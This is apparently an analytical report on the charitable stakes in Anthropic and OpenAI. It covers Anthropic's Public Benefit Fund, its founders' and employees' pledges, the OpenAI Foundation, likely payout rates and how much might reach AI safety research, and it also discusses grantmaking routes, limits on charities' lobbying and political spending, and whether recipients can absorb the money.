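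Anthropic's other charitable commitments are smaller but more definite. It has promised $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on work, $150 million for Claude Corps, and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area through 2027. Claude Corps places 1,000 fellows at nonprofits to help them use AI. The Bay Area money did not come from the Fund. If the Fund later pays for programmes like these, its spending will partly replace what Anthropic would have spent anyway.

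### How the Fund could grow

Anthropic's board may issue up to another 2% of the company's shares to the Fund each time the share price reaches a new milestone. The first milestone is $124.50, which is 50% above the baseline listing price of $83.

In the prospectus, each milestone is 50% above the previous one, so the second comes at $186.75 and the third at about $280. Anthropic's October announcement described "every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline", which could have meant equal steps of $41.50, with the third milestone at $207.50.

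The table assumes that Anthropic has 18 billion shares and issues no others, that the board adds the full 2% each time, and that the Fund gives nothing away.

| Share price | Value of Anthropic | Shares in the Fund | Fund's part of Anthropic | Value of the Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83 | $1.5tn | 847m | 4.7% | $70bn |
| $124.50 | $2.3tn | 1,207m | 6.6% | $150bn |
| $186.75 | $3.5tn | 1,574m | 8.4% | $294bn |
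| $280.13 | $5.4tn | 1,949m | 10.2% | $546bn |

Most of this growth would come from a higher share price. At $124.50, the Fund's original shares would be worth $105 billion and the added shares another $45 billion. Each addition would reduce every other owner's stake by about 2% once those shares left the Fund.

The shares must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and their average price over the ten days before the new shares are issued must also be above it. The price would have to rise 42% from its 23 November level to reach the first milestone. Even if that happened immediately, the board could not add shares before spring 2027.

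The board can also decline to add anything to the Fund. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant has a much higher threshold, a tenfold rise in the share price, but it gives the Foundation a right to the shares if the price reaches that level. Anthropic's Fund has no such right, and no outsider could insist on one.

Anthropic presents the growth rule as an alternative to the escalating stock awards that technology companies often give their executives. SpaceX, for example, gave Elon Musk 1.3 billion restricted shares tied to milestones before its listing in June 2026. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because Anthropic's leaders also receive large awards. Dario and Daniela Amodei each received shares and options in 2026 that would be worth about $505 million if Anthropic reached a value of $2 trillion, according to Gerut.

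### How firm each commitment is

Employees' pledges are smaller than either the founders' pledges or the Fund, but they are in some ways the firmest of these commitments.

| | Employees' pledges and match | Founders' pledges | Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Possibly, once Anthropic has promised a match; certainly, once a charity owns the shares | No | Anthropic has set the shares aside but still owns them through the Fund |
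| Who controls it? | Each employee, usually by recommending grants from a donor-advised fund | Each founder | Anthropic's board, until it approves another structure |
| When can it move? | Mostly from spring 2027 | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | No timetable |

Companies that go public usually promise their banks not to sell more shares for about six months, so the Fund may also have to wait until May 2027 to raise cash. After that, the board could act faster than thousands of separate donors. It could also leave the shares in the Fund for decades, and Anthropic has published no rule that would stop it from dissolving the Fund and taking the shares back. Dissolving the Fund would embarrass the company and might bring lawsuits from investors who had relied on its statements.

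Anthropic says the Fund, the founders' pledges and the employee programme together dedicate "roughly 20%" of its shares to the public good. It has not published how much each part contributes. The next table adds up the three parts, using TechCrunch's estimate to infer the numbers of employee and matching shares.

| Part | Shares | Share of Anthropic on 30 June 2026 | Share at the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
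| Public Benefit Fund | 847m | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Founders' pledges | 1,352m | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Employees' pledges | 242m | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Match | 558m | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Total | 2,999m | 17.7% | 16.7% |

The parts add up to about 17% or 18%, so "roughly 20%" is slightly high. To reach 20% on the June count, the employee programme would need about 1.2 billion shares, 50% more than TechCrunch's estimate implies. That estimate may be too low, or Anthropic may be including shares that employees have already given. Anthropic may also have left some of the shares promised to staff out of its count of the company's total shares, which would raise every percentage.

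The word "dedicate" is a bigger problem than the arithmetic, because the founders can revoke their pledges, which make up nearly half of the total, and Anthropic controls the subsidiary that holds more than a quarter of it.

### Taxes and regulation as alternatives

Bella DeVaan, who directs the Charity Reform Initiative at the Institute for Policy Studies, doubts that any AI company will willingly set aside enough to support everyone whom AI affects. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," she said in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026). She argued that the public, not the companies, should decide how they are regulated and what their charitable duties are. She also wants governments to do their own research on the benefits and harms of AI. In October she also called for tax reform and said that the companies' wealth "belongs to the public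 in the first place", because the country and the people who use their products helped create it.

Anthropic replies that its legal status as a public benefit corporation already commits it to more than profit. Daniela Amodei told Gamboa that this status helps investors, employees and outsiders understand the company's intentions "and hold us accountable to them". She has also said that Anthropic will be open about decisions that conflict with its commercial interests, and that its research teams work separately from its business teams so researchers can report when AI does harm.

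The accountability she describes is legally weak. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, so a worker who has lost her job to AI cannot. If the company is listed, shareholders may need a stake worth as much as $2 million to sue. No attorney general supervises the Fund as a charity, whereas those of California and Delaware supervise the OpenAI Foundation. DeVaan's criticism about who decides what the public needs applies fully to the Fund.

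The founders' giving may not replace taxes they would otherwise pay, because current law lets them hold the shares until they die without paying tax on the gain. If they instead sold the pledged shares at $83 each, they would owe up to about $27 billion in federal tax, because they paid very little for them. If they give the shares away, they avoid that tax and charities receive the full $112 billion. The founders will choose how that money is used, including the part that elected governments would have controlled if the shares had been sold and taxed.

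In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a tax on itself to pay for jobs that its AI destroys, according to a headline that Fortune ran beside Gamboa's article. Such a tax would meet part of DeVaan's demand, since Anthropic could not revoke it and its board would not choose who benefits. But only Congress or a state legislature can impose one, whereas the founders and the board can start giving as soon as the lockups end.

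## How much money there is, and how much could be spent each year

The charitable stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic are worth about $415 billion. This values Anthropic's shares at the November 2026 listing price of $83 a share, and the OpenAI Foundation's interest in OpenAI at the $167 billion in its tax filing. If the owners gave away 1.5% of the total each year, charities would receive about $6 billion annually, or about $42 billion at 10%. In 2026 the owners probably paid out less than $1 billion, partly because they could not yet sell most of the shares.

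### The formula

Every estimate of this money multiplies the same four numbers:

yearly giving = company value × share pledged × fraction honoured × payout rate

The share pledged is the part of the company that its owners have promised or set aside for charity. The fraction honoured is how much of that they eventually give. The payout rate is the share of the charitable assets that they give away in a year. If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion and its founders give all of a pledge covering 7.5% of the company, a 5% payout rate produces $5.6 billion a year. If they give only half of what they pledged, it produces $2.8 billion a year.

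Halving any of the four numbers halves the result, but some are much more uncertain than others. Most of the shares pledged are known to within a few percentage points from tax and stock market filings. Company values could plausibly halve or double within a couple of years. The fraction honoured cannot exceed 100%, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake already belongs to a charity. The payout rate matters most because it has a fortyfold range, from 0.6%, roughly the OpenAI Foundation's planned pace, to the 25% that some donor-advised funds reach.

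### Ransohoff's $370 billion

The best-known estimate is in *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff 2026). Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, added up three pools of money in May in what she called "napkin math". The last column of the table shows her figures recalculated for the same company values, using the stake sizes implied by OpenAI's spring fundraising and Anthropic's prospectus.

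| Pool | Ransohoff's calculation | Her figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $850bn × 26% | $220bn | $190bn |
| Anthropic's founders | $900bn × 13% × 80% | $90bn | $72bn |
| Anthropic's employees | $20bn–$40bn at an earlier valuation of $350bn, scaled up cautiously | $60bn | $43bn |
| Total | | $370bn | $305bn |

Ransohoff's figure for the OpenAI Foundation is too high because it uses the 26% stake the Foundation held in October 2025, before OpenAI sold $122 billion of new shares. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* put the stake at "over $180 billion" after that sale. Her range for the founders' share of Anthropic was 12% to 18%, and she chose a number near the bottom, but they turned out to own about 10%.

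The employee figure was the least well supported. It appears to come from Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Pre-IPO DAF Transfers*, which describes $20 billion to $40 billion as "already committed" to donor-advised funds. Employees had pledged shares by then but apparently still owned almost all of them. Scaling the middle of that range to a $900 billion valuation of Anthropic would give $77 billion. Ransohoff's $60 billion was therefore deliberately low, but it was still more than the later filing implies.

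Her total was therefore about $65 billion too high for the three pools she counted. But Anthropic had not yet announced its Public Benefit Fund, whose 5% share of the company would have been worth $45 billion at the time. Adding that share brings the recalculated total to $350 billion, close to hers.

Ransohoff then assumes that donors would want to spend 10% a year, which gives $37 billion. Her upper figure assumes that both companies double in value and that donors, worried about the effects of AI, raise their target to 15%. That gives $111 billion, which she rounds down to about $100 billion. She calls both figures intended spending and lists reasons why the real amount could be lower: the companies could run into trouble, their stock market listings could be delayed, or donors could prove more cautious. Some of these caveats were lost as the number spread, and The Next Web traced a rounded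 figure of $40 billion a year to her essay.

### TechCrunch's $156 billion

TechCrunch's estimate of 19 November covers only Anthropic and leaves out the founders. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) breaks the estimate down into $80 billion in the Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion in employees' pledges and $53 billion in matching shares, all valued at about $95 a share.

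The number of matching shares is more certain than the amount employees have pledged. Anthropic reported in its prospectus that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch used that number to estimate that employees had pledged $23 billion, but the result depends on how many of them have the old 3-to-1 match. Pledges would total about $18 billion if all of them had it, and $53 billion if all had the newer 1-to-1 match.

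Faisal and Canelakes both find that the Anthropic money equals about a quarter of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. This compares a stock of wealth with one year's giving. At a 5% payout rate, the $156 billion would provide $7.8 billion a year, or 1.3% of American giving.

### All four pools together

Anthropic's Fund, its founders and its employee programme together account for about three billion shares, so each $1 rise in the share price adds about $3 billion to the total. The table shows the value of all four pools at two sets of prices, and then at half the first set.

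| Pool | Listing price and tax filing | Early December 2026 | First column halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | $97bn | $35bn |
| Employees' pledges and match | $66bn | $92bn | $33bn |
| Founders' pledges | $112bn | $155bn | $56bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167bn | $275bn | $84bn |
| Total | $415bn | about $620bn | about $208bn |

The first column mixes dates, because the Foundation's $167 billion is from the end of 2025. That figure also includes $26.8 billion for the warrant. For the Foundation, the second column counts only its shares, at OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation. For Anthropic, it uses a price of $114.44 from the morning of 4 December. The second column is closer to current values, but $415 billion is a more cautious base for the calculations that follow.

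Anthropic's share price has swung widely in its first weeks of trading. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and fell as low as $73.85 the following week. They closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The rebound from that low added about $98 billion to the charitable total, more than fifty times the amount projected in Manifund's list of funders for all donations to AI safety in 2026. On 4 December the price briefly reached $124.17 before dropping back, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*, a Chinese market report. That peak was just short of the first milestone for enlarging the Public Benefit Fund.

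A fall by half would therefore not be extraordinary. Deutscher noted that, before the listing, one Anthropic shareholder reportedly suggested aiming for a valuation closer to $1 trillion than $1.5 trillion. At $1 trillion, Anthropic's three pools would be worth about $166 billion instead of $249 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell similar products to similar customers, so the same news may well hurt both, and all the charitable pools could shrink together.

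McIntire (2026) argues in *Always be closing* that nobody can calculate future gifts from valuations that may not last. His examples include FTX, the blood-testing company Theranos and the office-rental company WeWork. FTX and Theranos were frauds, so they are poor guides to companies with tens of billions of dollars in sales. WeWork is the better comparison. Private investors valued it at $47 billion, but it went public at about $9 billion and was worth less than $50 million when it filed for bankruptcy. Public investors paid more per share for Anthropic than private investors had, but they have not yet priced OpenAI's shares.

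The total also depends on how many of the promises are kept. Only the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion, or 40% of the $415 billion, already belongs to a charity. Employees' pledges and the match make up another 16%, some of which may be binding. The remaining $182 billion consists of pledges that Anthropic's founders can withdraw and shares that Anthropic still owns through its Fund. Eight of the 22 Giving Pledge signers who had died by 2025 had kept their promise. If Anthropic's founders gave the same proportion of the $112 billion they have pledged, they would give $41 billion, and the total would fall to $344 billion. This is only a rough estimate, because the proportion is based on 22 people and counts how many kept their promise, not how much money they gave.

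### Yearly giving at different payout rates

The next table assumes that every pledge holds.

| Payout rate | Yearly giving from $415bn | Compared with US giving in 2025 | If share prices halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $6bn | 1.0% | $3bn |
| 5% | $21bn | 3.4% | $10bn |
| 10% | $42bn | 6.7% | $21bn |

By Ransohoff's figures, the Gates Foundation spends about $9 billion a year. Annual spending from the AI money would be more than twice that at a 5% payout rate, and two-thirds of it at 1.5%.

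Actual payments have been far smaller. The OpenAI Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of its assets at the end of that year, although it had owned its shares for only two months. Between April and early December 2026 it paid out several hundred million dollars. If that means $700 million, it is about 0.4% of $167 billion. Donor-advised funds reportedly raised $250 million by selling Anthropic shares in February, but nobody has published how much of that went on to working charities. Even if all of it did, the $700 million and $250 million together would be only 0.2% of the $415 billion.

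Money can also sit in an intermediary fund before it reaches a charity. Anthropic's $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits, which is separate from the four pools, went into a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation. Canelakes reported that the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a homeless shelter, the charity GLIDE and a firefighters' toy programme. At that point, the $50 million donation was 100 times what charities had received from it.

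Payments in 2026 are a poor guide to later years, because Anthropic's lockups still apply and OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. 2028 will probably be the first full year in which the owners of all four pools can sell freely.

### What donors have paid out in the past

Ransohoff defends her 10% annual payout rate by noting that foundations pay out an average of 5% to 9% of their assets a year, and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. Her rate is slightly above the range for foundations and well below the range for donor-advised funds.

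Sceptics point out that rich people have historically given away about 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year while alive. The consulting group Bridgespan, for example, estimated that American families with more than $500 million gave away 1.2% of their assets in 2017. In *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, an article for the anti-poverty funder Mulago Foundation, Hughes-Smith (2026) cites the Giving Pledge's record as a reason not to be too confident in Ransohoff's range. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) recalls earlier excitement about the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott's gifts, and predicts that the AI money will also change less than people hope.

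Ransohoff's averages are percentages of money that donors have already put into a charitable vehicle, while the sceptics' figures are percentages of everything a rich person owns, including houses, businesses and money meant for children. Someone who intends to give away half of her wealth and gives 1.5% of the whole each year is paying out 3% of the charitable half. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80%, so giving 1.5% of their wealth each year would pay out 1.9% of the pledged shares. Applying 1.5% to the four pools therefore gives a slightly lower estimate than the historical record suggests.

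The record overstates how much working charities receive each year, because a rich donor's yearly giving usually includes transfers to her own foundation or donor-advised fund, which may not pass the money on until years later. Money that leaves a foundation can also stay under the donor's control. Most of what Elon Musk's $16 billion foundation gave in 2025 went to another Musk nonprofit, according to a Fortune headline beside Canelakes's article.

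Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna may be the closest precedent, since they too made a fortune in technology when they were young and became involved in effective altruism. They supplied roughly $800 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. Estimates of their wealth in recent years mostly range from $10 billion to $20 billion, so they gave about 4% to 8% of it. But they reached that pace slowly. Pollard reported that Coefficient has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014, an average of less than $700 million a year. Coefficient also took years to hire the staff who choose its grants.

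### Why the averages may not apply to shares in one company

Private foundations pay out at least 5% largely because the law requires it. They can count reasonable administrative costs towards that minimum. None of the four pools is in a private foundation today, so the rule doesn't apply to any of the $415 billion.

The average payout rate for donor-advised funds can also be high when much of the money in them is not being granted. Suppose a charity hosts two accounts worth $100 million in total. The owner of one leaves $90 million invested and recommends no grants. The owner of the other starts the year with $10 million, adds $10 million and grants all $20 million. The charity's payout rate, usually measured as a year's grants divided by the assets at the start of the year, is 20%, even though $90 million of the original $100 million was not granted. Someone who gives a fund $20 million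 of Anthropic shares in 2027 could behave like either owner.

Most foundations hold varied investments and can pay out 5% a year almost indefinitely, because they expect returns to replace what they spend. A foundation that owns shares in a single company takes a much greater risk when it promises a fixed budget. A foundation with $100 billion of shares might plan to spend $5 billion a year. If the share price halved, it would have to either cut its grants to $2.5 billion or pay out 10% of its assets, selling twice as many shares to raise the same $5 billion. Careful directors may therefore promise less from the start.

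A rising share price can also lower the payout rate. At OpenAI's latest valuation, the OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion pledge is less than 0.4% of the value of its shares, down from 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025. To keep its payout rate steady, the Foundation would have had to raise its grants by tens of percent within months, while it was still hiring the people to make them. Donors who expect the price to keep rising also have a reason to wait, since the shares they keep may fund more grants later.

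Anthropic's shares would be easier to sell than OpenAI's. Paying out 10% of the three Anthropic pools a year would mean selling about 300 million shares annually, less than a third of the number that investors bought in the listing. Anthropic also joins the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, TMTPost (钛媒体) reported, so funds that track the index will have to buy its shares. But to reach Ransohoff's rate, the OpenAI Foundation would have to sell almost $17 billion of unlisted shares a year, nearly as much as OpenAI is trying to raise.

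The risk of owning a single company's shares is also a reason to sell them early. A donor-advised fund can sell its Anthropic shares after the lockup, put the money into a mix of investments and make grants at whatever pace the donor likes. Owners who do this will be in the same position as the foundations and funds behind Ransohoff's averages, so those averages will be a better guide to how these owners behave. For the next two or three years, though, the overall payout rate seems much more likely to be well below 10% than above it.

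### What AI safety research might receive

PierreChuzeville built a forecasting model to estimate how much of Ransohoff's total might reach AI safety. The model starts with the gross assets and adjusts for how much the owners can sell, how fast they pay out the money and which causes they choose. Estimates of the gross assets roughly agree, so most of the disagreement comes from these adjustments.

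The table applies three possible shares for AI safety to the yearly totals from the $415 billion.

| Payout rate | 1% to AI safety | 5% to AI safety | 20% to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $62m | $310m | $1.2bn |
| 5% | $210m | $1.0bn | $4.2bn |
| 10% | $415m | $2.1bn | $8.3bn |

The smallest amount is about what Longview Philanthropy gave to AI safety in 2025, and the largest is almost fifteen times the $566 million that all the donors on Manifund's list gave that year. A middle case, with a 5% payout and a 5% share, would add about $1 billion a year and nearly triple the 2025 total. Under PierreChuzeville's stricter definition, the field received $220 million in 2025, and a 5% payout with a 1% share would almost double that. All of the projected amounts would halve if share prices halved.

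Recent grants give some idea of the share likely to go to AI safety. Roughly a third of the money that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 went to AI safety. About a quarter of what the OpenAI Foundation has announced for its own programmes in 2026 is for AI resilience, but model safety may account for only about 6%. Anthropic's employees have published no breakdown. Pollard reports that charities working on global health, extreme poverty and animal welfare all hope for their support, and Faisal lists the charity evaluator GiveWell and AI safety groups among the likely recipients.

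A single payout rate hides who would supply the money, because the four pools have such different owners. The next table therefore uses a separate illustrative assumption for each pool. In it, the OpenAI Foundation continues to spend $1 billion a year, and all its spending on AI resilience counts as safety. The founders and the Public Benefit Fund pay out 1.5%, the rate sceptics expect, while employees pay out Ransohoff's 10%, because most of their shares will sit in donor-advised funds. Founders and employees devote a tenth of their gifts to AI safety. The Fund has not promised to support such research, so the table counts none of its money as safety.

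| Pool | Assets | Payout rate | Yearly giving | Part for AI safety | AI safety receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pledges and match | $66bn | 10% | $6.6bn | 10% | $660m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167bn | 0.6% | $1.0bn | 25% | $250m |
| Founders' pledges | $112bn | 1.5% | $1.7bn | 10% | $170m |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | 1.5% | $1.1bn | 0% | $0 |
| Total | $415bn | 2.5% | about $10bn | about 10% | about $1.1bn |

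On these assumptions, AI safety would receive almost twice as much from AI company wealth each year as it received from all donors in 2025. Anthropic's employees would supply about 60% of that money, although their programme accounts for 16% of the assets. If they paid out 5% a year instead of 10%, AI safety would lose $330 million a year, which is more than the OpenAI Foundation would contribute in this example. If they gave AI safety a third of their grants, as Coefficient Giving does, they alone would provide about $2.2 billion a year.

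## How the money reaches research groups, and whether they can use it

Charitable money from Anthropic's staff can reach a research group directly or through an adviser, a pooled fund or a regranting programme. Most of these donors have full-time jobs and little experience of making grants, so a few dozen professionals may choose where much of the money goes. Research groups may struggle to hire fast enough to use the money. Tax law also bars charities from spending it on elections.

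### From a donor-advised fund to a laboratory

Suppose the engineer who joined Anthropic in 2023 has $20 million in a donor-advised fund, including the match, and wants to support a nonprofit lab that tests AI models. She can recommend a grant to the lab herself, and the host charity's tax return will list the payment without her name. Returns can come out more than ten months after the year they cover, so the public might not learn of a grant made in June 2027 until November 2028.

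She cannot use a donor-advised fund to pay a researcher who works alone, because these funds may not make grants to individuals. She can instead recommend a grant to another charity, which then pays the researcher.

If she does not know which laboratory to choose, she can ask an adviser such as Longview Philanthropy, which researches possible grants and recommends some. According to Transformer, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar services. She can also give to a pooled fund, whose staff choose the grants. Coefficient Giving has funds for particular causes, including AI safety, and looks for donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. If the engineer paid out 10% of her $20 million each year, she would give $2 million, eight times that amount.

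In a regranting programme, a funder gives several people a budget each and lets them choose the grants. The FTX Future Fund used this method in 2022, and Manifund has used it since.

| Route | Who chooses the research group | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The donor | The host charity's payment to the group, without the donor's name |
| Adviser | The donor, usually from the adviser's suggestions | The same payment, with no sign of the adviser's part in it |
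| Pooled fund | The fund's staff | The host's payment to the pooled fund, and the fund's own grants if it publishes them |
| Regranting | People who each control a budget | It varies; Manifund posts its grants online with the reasons for them |

A pooled fund makes it especially hard to tell which donors funded which research group. Even the group may not know that part of its grant came from Anthropic's staff unless it asks.

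### Why donors delegate

Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who has long criticised large-scale philanthropy, says that rich people in Silicon Valley usually want three things from their giving. They want it to be effective, they want to spend the money during their lifetimes, and they don't want to employ a large staff. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he argues that a donor can usually have only two of the three. Someone who wants to give away $20 million quickly without a staff will probably choose some poor grants. If she checks each one carefully by herself, it may take her decades. Reich's solution is to give through an organisation that already employs experts, such as Coefficient Giving. (Coefficient funds Asterisk, the magazine that published the conversation, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, was the other speaker.)

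New donors also know little about the problems they want to solve. Kat Rosqueta, who directs a philanthropy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told Transformer that people who have worked hard in one part of the technology industry have an "ignorance gap" about the needs of others. An Anthropic engineer may know a lot about AI safety research but is less likely to know which of two new laboratories has the better manager.

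A donor who cannot decide where to give may leave the money in a donor-advised fund. Reich points out that the fund's host earns fees on the assets it holds, so it gains nothing by urging donors to give sooner. He advises donors to commit to giving away 10% or 20% of the balance each year.

Delegation lets a few people decide where a lot of money goes. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient, estimated that a new grantmaker there would direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At that rate, between seven and 22 people could direct the $660 million a year that Anthropic's employees give to AI safety in the example above. Muehlhauser was trying to recruit grantmakers, so he had a reason to stress how much each one matters. But Coefficient has a large AI budget and a small staff, so his estimate is plausible.

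If 200 employees give separately and 190 of them turn down an unusual project, the other ten can still fund it. If they pool their money in one fund and its staff turn the project down, the project gets none of it. The staff may make better decisions on average than the donors would, but nobody else corrects their mistakes. The problem is worse if the staff of different funds have similar training and opinions.

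Berger expects new donors to defer to organisations like his for "well under 50 percent" of their money. He notes that roughly half of the new money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which makes its own decisions, and that Coefficient was only about a tenth the size of the Gates Foundation in 2025. These figures are reassuring for philanthropy as a whole but less so for AI safety, where Coefficient still supplies more than half of the funding.

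Some people want funding to be more concentrated. FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research, cites as a model Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division from 1932. Weaver spent about 80% of his budget on molecular biology for about two decades, although many of the key experiments barely worked in the first five years. By 1965, 15 of the 18 Nobel Prize winners in the field had received Rockefeller money, on average about twenty years before their prizes. The newsletter recommends that AI donors find several people like Weaver and give each one a large budget for a long time.

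This is a good argument for patience but a weaker one for concentration, because historians would not remember a funder who had put 80% of a budget into a field that failed the way they remember Weaver. Backing several people like Weaver with different ideas would reduce the risk, and regranting programmes already do this with smaller sums.

### What charities may not do in politics

Most of the engineer's $20 million can only go to charities, which may not support candidates. The ban covers public statements as well as money, and a charity that breaks it can lose its tax exemption, according to *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*, published by the IRS, the US tax authority. A charity may publish voter guides or hold debates, but only if it favours no candidate.

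Lobbying means asking legislators to support or oppose legislation, or urging the public to ask them. A charity can choose the spending test, under which the limit on its lobbying spending rises with its budget up to the $1 million cap. The table applies the scale in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* to research groups of five sizes.

| Group's yearly budget | Most it may spend on lobbying | Share of budget |
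|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| $2 million | $250,000 | 12.5% |
| $10 million | $650,000 | 6.5% |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% |
| $100 million | $1 million | 1% |

A charity may use only a quarter of its lobbying limit for appeals to the public. It pays a 25% tax on any spending over the limit, and it loses its exemption if it regularly spends more than one and a half times the limit. Fewer than 2% of eligible charities have chosen this test, according to Chung (2024), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, a report for the US Congress. The rest must keep lobbying from becoming a "substantial part" of their work, a term with no fixed numerical definition.

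These rules leave plenty of room for policy research. Chung lists activities that generally do not count as lobbying, including nonpartisan studies, testimony a legislature has officially requested, and talks with government agencies about matters other than legislation. For example, a laboratory can publish a study showing that AI models help people carry out cyberattacks, and it can explain the results to a congressional committee that invites it. But if the study includes a page asking readers to call their senators about a particular bill, the cost of that page counts as lobbying.

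Charities also cannot avoid the limit by giving to an advocacy group, since the tax authorities may treat a gift to a group that lobbies as lobbying by the charity. The engineer therefore has to support advocacy groups from outside her donor-advised fund, which costs her much more. With the match, giving shares to charities costs her about 10 cents for each dollar they receive. If she gives $1 million of shares to a 501(c)(4), she gets no deduction and presumably no match, so she gives up the $764,000 she could have kept by selling them, or about 76 cents for each dollar the group receives. Anthropic's programme therefore steers its employees' money towards research and service charities and away from politics.

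### Public First Action

Anthropic makes its own political donations outside the charitable system. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), campaigns for rules on AI safety and works with politicians of both main parties. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the group on 12 February (Anthropic, 2026) and gave another $20 million in July. Spending $40 million on lobbying in a year through charities would have required at least 40 of them, each with a budget of at least $17 million and each spending up to its lobbying limit.

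Sources disagree about whether this money helps candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first gift as support for a group that backs congressional candidates. When it announced the second gift, Anthropic (2026) wrote that both gifts were only for public education and policy work, and that the money "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate".

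*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) distinguishes the nonprofit from the Public First super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Anthropic gave to the nonprofit, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC network. Public First's network and its main rival, Leading the Future, together spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York. OpenAI's president and some of its investors fund Leading the Future, which supports lighter regulation.

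Despite Anthropic's restriction, its money can still indirectly influence elections. If Anthropic pays for Public First Action's educational work, the group can use more of its other donors' money for campaigns. A 501(c)(4) must also keep election work from becoming its primary activity, so spending more on education allows it to spend more on elections. Anthropic's two gifts made up at most about 40% of the group's income by late July, since the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

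The election results are weak evidence of what the money achieved. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the Democrats backed by Public First's network won, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. But Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives that day, and many of the Democrats the network backed would probably have won without its help.

The Campaign Legal Center, which works for stricter rules on political money, objects to AI political spending on both sides. Its report *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, their leaders and their investors to super PACs and to groups that do not name their donors. The total includes both Anthropic and OpenAI, although they support opposing networks. The center objects that a few very rich companies and people dominate the debate over how they should be regulated,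 which applies whether a company wants strict rules or light ones. Anthropic can answer that without its money the other side would have been largely unopposed.

### Whether there are enough recipients

Ransohoff worries that too few charities can use the new money well. She compared $50 billion a year, a figure within her range of estimates, with the budgets of organisations she admires. That sum would fund 333 organisations the size of the Arc Institute, a biomedical research institute that spends about $150 million a year, or 5,000 the size of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that spends about $10 million. Even the $21 billion from a 5% payout on the $415 billion would fund 140 the size of the Arc Institute or 2,100 the size of the Institute for Progress.

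The comparison makes the task look harder than it is, because both organisations are young and fairly small. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) points out that the United States already has 1.8 million nonprofits, which receive roughly $600 billion in gifts each year, and argues that no new set of institutions is needed to handle AI wealth.

The Center for Global Development, a think tank that studies poverty in developing countries, argues that donors could spend the whole amount in that field alone. Its *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively* notes that the US government disbursed about $50 billion in foreign aid in 2025, down from an average of about $75 billion over the previous three years. Some charities already spend more than $1 billion a year each. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, could use $4–5 billion by 2030 just to expand malaria vaccination. GiveDirectly,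 which sends cash to poor households, spent about $100 million abroad in 2024 and says it could deliver $1.4 billion within a few years.

This case has some weak points. The think tank's sample budget of $50 billion includes one-off and multi-year costs, so it does not prove that donors could spend that much every year. Its authors have worked closely with some of the charities they recommend, as they acknowledge. They also agree with Ransohoff that the organisations that choose grants, such as GiveWell and Coefficient, would have to grow five or ten times larger. Another article in the same series, the Center for Global Development's *How to Spend Your AI Philanthropy on Education*, warns that charities delivering services in person are hard to expand, and includes GiveDirectly in the warning.

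Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, shares the concern. "The challenge is that deploying philanthropic capital is hard," he told Pollard. Even if Anthropic's share price rises, someone still has to define a project, find a person to lead it, agree on a budget and check the results.

Extra money is harder to use in AI safety than in global health. A vaccination programme can spend it on more doses of a vaccine that already works, but a safety laboratory also needs more good research ideas and more people able to carry them out.

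### How fast research groups can grow

If a safety researcher costs $500,000 a year, including computing power and support staff, the extra $1 billion a year from a 5% payout and a 5% share for AI safety would pay for 2,000 researchers, or 100 new groups of 20.

If existing groups tried to use the money by doubling every year, a group of 20 would have 160 people after three years. At the end of each year, at least half its staff would have worked there for less than twelve months. Some technology companies have grown this fast, but a research group depends on experienced people to train newcomers and catch their mistakes.

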